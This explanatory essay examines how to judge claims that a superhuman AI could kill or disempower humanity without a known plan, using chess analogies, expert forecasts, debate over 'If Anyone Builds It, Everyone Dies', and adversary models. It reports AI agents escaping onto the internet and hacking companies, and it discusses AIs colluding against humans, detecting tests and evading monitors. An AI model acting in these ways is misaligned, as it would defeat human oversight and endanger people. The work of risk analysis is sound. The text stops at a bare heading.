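# How to assess what a superhuman AI could do to cause mass harm without knowing its plan

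## What is being asked, and why nobody can supply the plan

Many researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that a superhuman AI could kill or overpower most of humanity. "Superhuman" here means better than the best humans at the tasks that matter for the question, but not all-knowing or all-powerful. People who hear the warning tend to ask how such a system would do it. The researchers cannot tell them, because nobody knows what an opponent more capable than any person would choose to do. Methods from security planning, statistics and other fields still make it possible to judge the claim without knowing the plan. The lack of a plan does not show that the warning is empty, as some listeners conclude, or that the details do not matter because a clever enough machine would find a way, as others do.

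The exchange reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, published in October, Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg asked, "But how, exactly? What are the specifics?" He put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini. It listed four categories of risk, including a machine that "neutralizes" people who get in the way of its goal, and Steinberg again asked how.

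Better-informed critics make the same complaint. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science but only "two or three vague paragraphs" to the killing. Some of those who warn about AI do offer a concrete scenario. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, described one to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

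A story of this kind describes one plan, a specific sequence of actions that leads to an outcome. A route is a broad family of plans that rely on the same means, such as nuclear weapons. Named routes are those that people have described, and there may also be unnamed ones. Showing that one plan would fail does not show that the other plans in its route would fail, or that plans in unnamed routes would. An outcome can also fall short of mass death. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that hold decisive power, and it could happen before anyone has died.

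### How far the estimates differ

People in the field often reduce the danger to a single percentage, which they call p(doom). The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no number but calls extinction "the expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position". Another mathematician, Sergiu Klainerman, considers predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

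Part of the spread comes from the word "doom", which different speakers attach to different events. The estimates in the table all date from 2025 or 2026. Two of them come from AI safety researchers: Geoffrey Irving, who gave his in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

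| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Buck Shlegeris | Within a year, AI with the wrong goals ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Maybe 20% | Wennerberg |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
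| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |

Larger groups usually give lower figures. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard, whose median was about 50%. That audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Discussion does not necessarily close such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the source of their dispute. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried experts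 put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%.

In May and June 2026, the same institute asked a panel of experts about a more exact event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. By 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%. There is some reason to give the higher figures more attention. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics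 by 2040. This happened in September 2026, which suggests that the panel expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, though one early success does not refute a 60% forecast.

Differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap between forecasts. In September 2026 the institute also collected forecasts from four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median probability of an AI catastrophe on the 10% scale within twelve months as 0.01%. Shlegeris's event is broader because it includes lesser disasters, but his estimate is 2,000 times higher.

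The journalist Amanda Shendruk argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that all such numbers are hunches expressed as percentages, because nobody has measured anything. Hinton more or less agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess". The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to estimates near zero, and a reader who rejects every number still has to decide how seriously to take the warning.

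AI systems have changed quickly. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, lists programming, mathematics, research, tool use and coherent work over long periods among the abilities of today's leading AI, and thinks that together they make it plausible for AI systems to design their own, better successors. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together, by Klainerman's account. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on conventional prediction questions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies over the summer of 2026. Even so, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of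 control, according to Axios. Christiano told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

### Four meanings of "plausible"

Both sides rely on Conitzer's word "plausible", which can stand for at least four different claims. The physicist Michael Nielsen helps to distinguish them in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there are simple "recipes for ruin", ways to destroy the world that people have so far been too ignorant to find.

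The least demanding claim is that a catastrophe is consistent with physics. Nielsen's example is ice-nine, an invented form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any ordinary water it touches. If ice-nine were likely to form by chance, it would have done so long ago and the oceans would be solid. Nielsen finds this only somewhat reassuring, because it leaves open whether somebody could design it.

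A catastrophe may be physically possible and still not be achievable with available means. One of Nielsen's questions to the oracle therefore limits the means to $10,000, a month's work and a bright teenager. Available means depend on who is acting, and an AI with a bank account has fewer than one that runs a country's factories. Intelligence can replace some resources but not all. Nielsen observes that the very clever physicists who looked for the Higgs boson still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. Kaveh's main objection also concerns available means. Kaveh doubts that a superintelligence could haul enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation by 2030, but does not dispute the idea of a superintelligence.

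Even if a workable recipe exists, the AI must be able to discover it. Nielsen thinks it is "by no means obvious" that an AI could find a recipe just because one exists, since even a mind far beyond ours might be far from knowing everything. Some facts have to be observed. Nobody could deduce from a perfect theory of physics that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolution. Thought alone can discover much more where an accurate theory already exists. For example, people worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, from existing ideas about computation.

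Finally, "plausible" can mean likely to happen. For that, someone or something has to want the outcome or be willing to cause it, safeguards have to fail, and people have to miss their chance to step in.

The chance that a single plan ends in catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the four claims, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. Here p₁ is the probability that physics permits the plan, p₂ that it is achievable if physics permits it, p₃ that the AI finds it given both, and p₄ that the AI or a person then carries it out successfully. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.0225. Two people who agree on all four values may still disagree about whether the plan is plausible, because one is thinking of the 90% chance that physics permits it and the other of the roughly 2% chance that it ends in catastrophe. The product is also a poor guide to the overall danger, because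 there may be very many plans, and the chance that at least one succeeds can be far higher than the chance of success for any one plan that somebody writes down.

### Three paradoxes of persuasion

The direct way to settle the argument would be to produce a plan and let others check it. Nielsen describes three obstacles to this, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

A convincing plan for catastrophe would itself be dangerous. The more precisely someone describes the steps, the stronger the case for the warning, and the more useful the description is to anyone who wants to follow it. Even partial progress has this effect, such as showing that a difficult step is easier than people had assumed. Nielsen compares it to your boss asking you to make the case for firing you, which you would have good reason to do badly. He once heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly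 how things will go wrong. He sympathises, but thinks the vagueness should be preserved. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether someone is withholding a plan or has none, so secrecy can justify the missing detail without adding to the evidence for the warning.

A convincing warning also changes behaviour. If someone in the early 1940s had published a sound proof that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them and cause that catastrophe. Nielsen gives the milder example of climate change, where better understanding of the danger helped drive investment in renewable energy. So anyone forecasting a disaster has to state what response they assume. Christiano's estimate of one in three applies only if nobody slows down. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead assumed that smaller disasters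 would lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Because of such assumptions alone, two people who agree on what AI can do could give very different probabilities. The effect of people's responses is also why Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", which he has heard people at AI companies use as if their own choices didn't affect the probability.

The third paradox comes from the definition of superhuman. If people can describe a plan in detail, thinking of it didn't require a superhuman mind. Novelists have the same trouble with characters much cleverer than themselves, and the writer Vernor Vinge spoke of "an opaque wall across the future". This makes the demand for a plan hard to satisfy. If someone gives a warning without a plan, the critic says there is none, and if they include one, the critic can answer that people thought of it too and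 could prepare for it. Nielsen's wording needs one qualification, though, because a plan that people can imagine may still require more speed, coordination or patience than any human group has. For example, anyone can describe a chess player who examines millions of positions a second, but no human can play that way.

Nielsen insists that these obstacles exist whether the fear is well founded or "total baloney", and that they hinder sceptics as much as people who warn of the danger. "You have no detailed scenario" is a reasonable objection to warnings about a meteor strike or a natural pandemic, because anyone who had such a scenario could safely publish it. The objection is much weaker for AI, because people have good reason not to publish a detailed scenario. Refuting the published scenarios does not help the sceptic either, since they are only the ones that humans could think of. Nielsen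 believes this is why so many people, lacking decisive arguments, settle the question by "vibe and tribe".

### Two opposite errors

Without a plan to examine, it is easy to mistake what nobody has imagined for what is impossible. Nielsen asks readers to picture describing fire to someone who has never seen it. Something that chars what it touches, keeps itself going and can destroy an area the size of a country would sound ludicrous. He has found that many scientists with a long view of technology take recipes for ruin seriously, and thinks this is because they know how unlikely many properties of matter seemed before they were discovered. Kaveh comes close to the error, at least in the title. The essay concentrates on one published scenario, *AI 2027*, and finds its logistics hopeless. The title's "probably ever" would follow only if the same bottlenecks stopped every other plan too.

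Treating intelligence as unlimited power is an equally easy mistake, and Kaveh has the stronger argument on this point. Some authors write as though a superintelligence could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, or as though the smarter side must win in the physical world as it does in chess. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, also thinks people can reasonably disbelieve talk of godlike abilities. A superhuman AI would still have to obey the laws of physics, and would probably find some computing problems as intractable as people do.

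An exchange that Nielsen reports shows how hard it can be to avoid both errors. He had suggested that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone, because it would have lacked experiments and good enough models of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was reason enough for it to take very large explosions seriously, since nobody at the time could explain what powered the sun. They can both be right, because a sufficiently good mind might have suspected from sunlight alone that some immense source of energy existed, and still have needed decades of laboratory work to release any of it.

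An assessor who has no plan can still proceed in steps. The assessor can start by asking whether a result can be predicted without predicting the moves that lead to it, then describe the AI's goals, skills, access and resources, and decide how much harm counts. One workable plan is enough to show that the danger is possible, and a RAND Corporation study of extinction can be used to test that kind of argument. The danger would be impossible if there were a limit that no plan could get around. Most cases fall between these two, and the assessor then needs evidence on how far skill makes up for fewer resources and on how thorough any failed search for a plan has been. It makes sense to estimate a probability only after these steps, with part of it assigned to plans that nobody has described.

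## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They still had good reason to expect it to do well, because they had built it to search for winning moves and knew it searched effectively.

The rule behind this is Vinge's Principle, named after Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website that explained ideas about AI, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you cannot predict all of its moves.

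The principle allows for many correct guesses, since even a beginner can tell that a strong player will probably recapture after losing a queen. It also concerns prediction without a machine's help. Anyone could get every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper, as a reader of the Arbital entry objected, but this would take far too long to be useful. Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million possible moves per second. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of that work, and over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes. A second computer running the same program could do it easily, which matters if the people facing a superhuman AI have AI of their own.

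Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being fairly sure of the result. It differs from plain ignorance because it still allows a testable prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* with a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. An amateur trying to predict the next move can only guess whatever looks best, and so makes the same guess for both players. But the amateur's belief that Kasparov is better still predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

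In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that the drive will end at the airport, even without knowing where it starts. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Your beliefs about each move in a chess game don't determine your beliefs about the result, even though the result follows from the moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal option. Another player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from your list, so if you gave a certain knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. In any given position, you have the same expectations about the next move from both players, yet you should expect to do far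 better against RandomBlue.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Every position offers a natural move and a strange move, and exactly one of them is sound. As far as you can judge, the natural move is the sound one 95% of the time. Deep Blue calculates which move is sound and plays it, so you expect it to play the natural move with 95% probability. RandomBlue also plays the natural move with 95% probability, but it picks at random, regardless of which move is sound. Its chance of playing the sound move is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Suppose that one unsound move loses the game and that each player makes 40 moves. Deep Blue never plays an unsound move, while RandomBlue has a 0.905⁴⁰, or about 2%, chance of avoiding one for the whole game.

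Now suppose your opponent plays the strange move, which you had given only a 5% chance of being sound. Both players were 5% likely to play it. If Deep Blue played it, the move must be sound, and you have learned that you misjudged the position. If RandomBlue played it, the chance that it is sound is still 5%, and you have very probably won. The real Deep Blue was fallible and lost the first game of the 1997 match, so a strange move from it was only probably good.

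This difference could not arise for someone with unlimited time to think, because they would work out which move was sound. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out. When a better player's move surprises you, you learn something about those consequences that you had missed.

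An action by an AI that no expert expected could therefore come from deeper insight or from something close to chance, so an assessor has to check whether it worked. As chess programs improved, their surprising moves became more likely to reflect insight. Yudkowsky recalls on the Future of Life Institute's website that people used to explain early programs by their quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. Those explanations later stopped working, and a master's best guess at the program's move became the same as the master's best guess at the best move.

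### How many options a player has

Superhuman intelligence gives a player no advantage in tic-tac-toe against someone who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for that person to play perfectly and force at least a draw. Most situations outside board games are much less simple.

*Rich domain*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its options are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules give people no easy way to prove that an outcome is out of reach. Chess played strictly by the rules meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because the rules allow some proofs. For example, a player with only a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however clever that player is.

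The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than chess or Go played strictly by the rules, because real players can act outside the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referee and switching the pieces while nobody is looking. Computers have found options of this kind without great intelligence. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, which produced a clock circuit by turning its transistors into a radio.

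An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot anticipate all the strategies it might use. The classic cause is superior intelligence, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a less competent system can also surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to handle. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. So an AI's unpredictability alone does not show that it would win.

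In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they would not know the facts that make it work. A committee of the best 11th-century experts would probably have rejected the sketch too, so asking experts whether a plan looks workable can miss plans of this kind.

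Nobody can name a modern equivalent of the air conditioner, because anyone who named one would already have thought of it. Such unforeseen options have existed in the past, but we don't know how many remain or whether any of them could cause mass harm. Arbital's working assumption is that any superintelligence that can do more than report which mathematical statements have proofs has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable.

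### From the chessboard to the world

Stockfish, a free chess program, would beat almost any reader of this page, and the reader can be sure of that without studying its moves. That confidence depends on several conditions. Stockfish pursues the predicted outcome, is stronger in the domain that matters, has room to manoeuvre and does not start from a lost position, and its opponent has no comparable program to help. These conditions are easy to overlook because an ordinary game of chess guarantees most of them, but someone who applies the inference to a superhuman AI has to defend each one separately.

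**Pursuing the outcome.** This condition carries over least well from chess. Programmers give a chess program its goal, so everyone knows what it is, but a large AI model's goals come out of training, and nobody can read them in the same way. Chess is also a game in which one side's win is the other's loss, whereas in most of life both parties can get what they want. In the example of the drive through an unknown city, if you don't know where your friend wants to go, you can only predict that you will reach your friend's destination. Skill alone therefore supports the prediction that a superhuman AI will get what it wants. Predicting mass death also requires a reason to think that the AI would want it, or would want something that leads to it.

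An AI can win by being stronger than people in the domain that matters, without being better at everything. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human. Its rating is 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who is d points stronger has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a gap of 818 points gives odds of about 110 to 1. But those ratings come from very large numbers of games, and there is no comparable rating for taking over a country. Strong results in mathematics or programming are evidence about some of the skills involved, but weaker evidence about others, such as judging how a government will respond or running a factory.

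**Room to manoeuvre.** The world is about as rich as a domain can be, so this condition carries over well for an AI that can act freely in it, but less well for one that can only answer a narrow kind of question. A domain's richness also depends partly on what people can prove about it. An outcome may be impossible even if we can't prove it is, because physical or practical limits may apply to every plan.

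We can predict that the stronger player will win only if its position is not already lost. With only a king left, the chess engine Stockfish would lose to any competent club player who still had a queen. A superhuman AI would probably begin on computers that other people own, guard and can switch off, so those people would have some control over its starting position. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus discusses the book's story about an AI called Sable that gets past one obstacle after another. He treats the obstacles as places where people could stop a real Sable, for example by heeding warning signs in its reasoning or by making it harder to steal a copy of the model. Intelligence, he writes, "is not the same as power". A bad starting position may still be winnable, and games played at a material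 handicap offer some evidence of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

We can no longer predict that the amateur will lose if the amateur also has a copy of Stockfish and plays the moves it suggests. People might likewise have powerful AI on their side, and Kraus expects there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence appears. He reports Yudkowsky and Soares's answer that people would not know how to steer any of these agents well enough to keep them loyal, so the agents could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This would be like the amateur's copy of Stockfish secretly helping the opponent. Kraus replies that aligning AI, or getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, may be easier than they think and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

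Neither side of this argument has much direct evidence. Collusion among many AIs could fail if one of them sided with humans and exposed the rest, and people could offer it something in return. Companies also inspect their own systems, and systems from rival companies may have little reason to trust one another. But very capable and widely used AIs could probably find ways to communicate, and people might struggle to make any of them a credible offer.

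The answer also depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. An amateur helped by a ten-year-old copy of Stockfish would still lose to the current version. Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible* (Asterisk, 2025) argues that the book assumes a single AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter. She says this requires a "fast takeoff", a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends this premise. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. He could be right, because the chess inference requires a gap between the attacker and the best defence, and such a gap could arise in more than one way. But if AI progresses gradually and several developers stay close together, the case depends much more on the claim that the defenders' AIs would all be disloyal.

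### The argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The chess inference is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone but not how it would do so. They separate "hard calls" from "easy calls" in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but someone who buys one ticket can safely predict that it will lose. Nobody can track the molecules of an ice cube in hot water, but the cube will melt. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares claim, "we know where almost all paths lead". Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in his review of the book that they do not commit to a date for superintelligence or to the steps by which it would defeat people. He breaks their case into three claims: that superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend,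 that it could achieve those goals best without thriving humans, and that it would be capable of killing everyone.

It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt and that Stockfish will beat a strong player, but for different reasons. The ice cube melts because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are melted ones, so nothing needs to steer it there. Very few sequences of moves would beat a strong player, and Stockfish wins because it finds one. The claim that AI would be capable of killing everyone relies on the Stockfish kind of reasoning. The claim about its goals is closer to the ice cube, because it depends on most possible goals being bad for people. Counting possibilities only works if we know how likely each one is. Physicists know this for molecules, but nobody knows it for the goals that training produces, and training may well favour some goals strongly over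 others.

The authors also compare fighting a superintelligence to sending a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. This shows how large a gap in technology can be, but the modern army already has its weapons. The AI would have to acquire an advantage of that size while people might be trying to stop it.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

If people predict only the final result and can't name the plan, it may seem that no observation could count against their prediction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their stake in the dispute is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

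Barnett and his co-authors ask for a theory that also makes predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they find no predictions about earlier systems in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training did not cover, they write, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that friendly behaviour shows little about an AI's real goals, since many different goals could produce it. Barnett and his co-authors respond by comparing the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous, but the plot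 remains implausible without specific evidence. They also compare the book's method to theology, since it reasons at length about ultrapowerful beings that nobody has observed.

The cookie example is a good argument against counting possible goals, but it is a weaker comparison with AI, because we know how rarely coworkers poison each other and have no such record for superhuman AI. The charge also mainly concerns the theory of what AIs will want. The claim that a stronger agent tends to get its way in a rich domain can be tested whenever two agents of different strength compete.

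In a point-by-point reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, S.K. objects that no known AI model could take over the world or survive without people. An AI that tried would gain nothing, so we can learn little from the absence of attempts. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost argues that logical arguments are evidence too, so if people can devise a deceptive strategy that present models are too weak to carry out, they have some reason to worry about stronger models.

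Both replies are reasonable, but S.K.'s also implies that quiet years cannot support the theory. Suppose the theory gives a 99% chance that no weak AI will attempt a takeover this year, and the rival theory gives 100%. A year without an attempt then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 0.99, which barely changes them. S.K. is right that quiet years do not refute the theory, but anyone who is very confident in it must have got that confidence from somewhere else.

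The same rule applies to bad news. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026 were not trying to exterminate anybody, as far as anyone has shown, but well-controlled systems should not have done what they did. Anyone who counts that episode in the theory's favour has to accept that earlier years without one counted against it, at least slightly. Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to do this, and calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion as their book by 2008, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. The book now cites the growing of AI through training as a reason for the danger. Collier's complaint is more serious than Mechanize's, partly because Collier also worries about superintelligence.

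Defenders of the book can fairly reply that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the half-life on enormous numbers of other atoms. Good theories about endpoints usually also predict something that happens sooner. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell colleagues where to look for it next month.

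### What would count against the inference

Nobody can run the final contest as an experiment, so the evidence has to come from testing the conditions. When an AI makes a choice that experts did not expect, they could check later whether it worked better or worse than the one they would have made. If its surprising choices in business, military exercises or computer security mostly turn out to be mistakes, the AI is more like RandomBlue than Deep Blue in those domains, however well it does in mathematics.

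Contests against fixed defences would test how much extra skill helps. The inference would lose support if AIs with the same resources and access stopped winning more often as they became more capable. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast models read a powerful AI's memory, messages and other output for signs of malice. Researchers could test this by instructing strong AIs to get past weaker monitors. If the monitors kept catching them as the gap in ability grew, that would be good evidence that a weaker defender can withstand a stronger attacker. Researchers could also give AIs from different developers a chance to collude, and see whether they take it or report one another.

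Goals are harder to test. If an AI stays obedient when disobedience would benefit it and it has no reason to think anyone is watching, that is some evidence that its developers have succeeded. But S.K. believes today's leading AIs can probably tell when they are being tested. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave outside it.

All these tests involve AIs that are too weak to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this severely limits the tests, because methods that work on weak AIs also have to work, on the first try, once an AI is strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period, and give Microsoft as an example of something that nobody could easily switch off but that couldn't easily take over the world. The two sides could settle part of this disagreement by writing down in advance how they expect the next generation of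 AI to do on each test. Tests on weak systems deserve more weight if results from one generation keep predicting the next, and reassuring results deserve less if they stop doing so.

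## Describing the opponent by its means and the harm by a threshold

An assessor can leave a superhuman AI's plan open, but has to specify the harm and the means available to the AI. The claim that "a superhuman AI could destroy us" specifies neither, so nobody can assess it as it stands. One person may picture an AI confined to a single data centre and another an AI that runs a national army, and they can argue about the claim without actually disagreeing.

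### Fixing the harm

For mass death, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a threshold of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is now roughly 830 million people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three other endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living members of the species remain.
- **Irreversible collapse:** humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although some people may survive.
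- **Permanent disempowerment:** people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it, although they may be alive and even prosperous.

The choice of endpoint can reverse the answer. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would pass the threshold for mass death many times over, but it would not be extinction, because about 8.3 million people would still be alive. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. Showing that some people would survive rebuts the claim about extinction but not the one about mass death. The endpoint in the RAND study was extinction, so the doubts it raises do not automatically apply to lesser disasters. Extinction could also happen without passing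 the panel's threshold, for example if people became unable to have children and the last generation died of old age.

Disempowerment needs a different kind of evidence. An assessor has to show how people would permanently lose the ability to take back decisions they had handed to AI. Showing that they would hand over many decisions is not enough, because they may still be able to take them back. Loss of control is easier to assess because it need not be permanent, and permanence is hard to check by any particular date.

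Official thresholds for harm are far lower than any of these. In OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A tenth of humanity is more than 16 million times 50 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. So when a company reports a catastrophic risk, readers need to know which definition it used before they compare the report with an estimate of extinction. A definition based on deaths and economic losses can also miss disempowerment if people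 stay healthy and rich.

### Fixing the opponent's means

An adversary model describes an opponent's goals, skills, access and resources without specifying its plan. For a superhuman AI, it should cover at least the AI's skills, how many copies are running and how fast, what it can access, its money, its allies and how long it can act before anyone notices.

The number of copies and their speed determine how much mental work the AI can do. Suppose 10,000 copies, as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, each work ten times as fast as a person for 30 days without rest. Together they do 72 million hours of work at human speed, or about 36,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, which is more than most research institutes will ever do. But however many copies it has, the AI cannot finish a six-month experiment in those 30 days. An assessor should therefore record the total work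 and the time available separately.

Access covers whatever the AI can act on directly, such as the internet, a company's internal network or factory machinery. Allies include other AI systems and people, whether or not those people know what they are helping with. The time before detection matters because people can respond once they notice an attack. It is also the hardest entry to estimate, since it depends on the defenders as much as on the AI.

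Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already describes some human opponents by their means. One of its thresholds for weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. An AI that helps the team little may help the beginners a great deal, so what "a terrorist" could do with AI depends on the terrorist's skills and resources.

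Asking why an AI would cause harm doesn't answer whether it could, so motive needs its own estimate. When Anthropic describes AI systems that could carry out sabotage, it asks what they could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident. This lets people study an AI's abilities without first determining its motives. The probability of harm from a deliberate attempt is P(attempt) × P(success if attempted). A 2% chance of an attempt with a 50% chance of success gives 1%, and so does a 50% chance of an attempt with a 2% chance of success. Safety depends heavily on the AI staying well behaved in the first case and mostly on the defences in the second. Even a perfectly obedient AI can be dangerous if a person directs it to cause harm.

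Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks don't clearly involve one. An AI might cause great harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, or several systems might fail together although each works as intended. An adversary model can cover side effects if the assessor asks what the AI could cause as well as what it could achieve on purpose. It is poorly suited to joint failures, which require a study of how the systems depend on one another.

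### Security against every strategy

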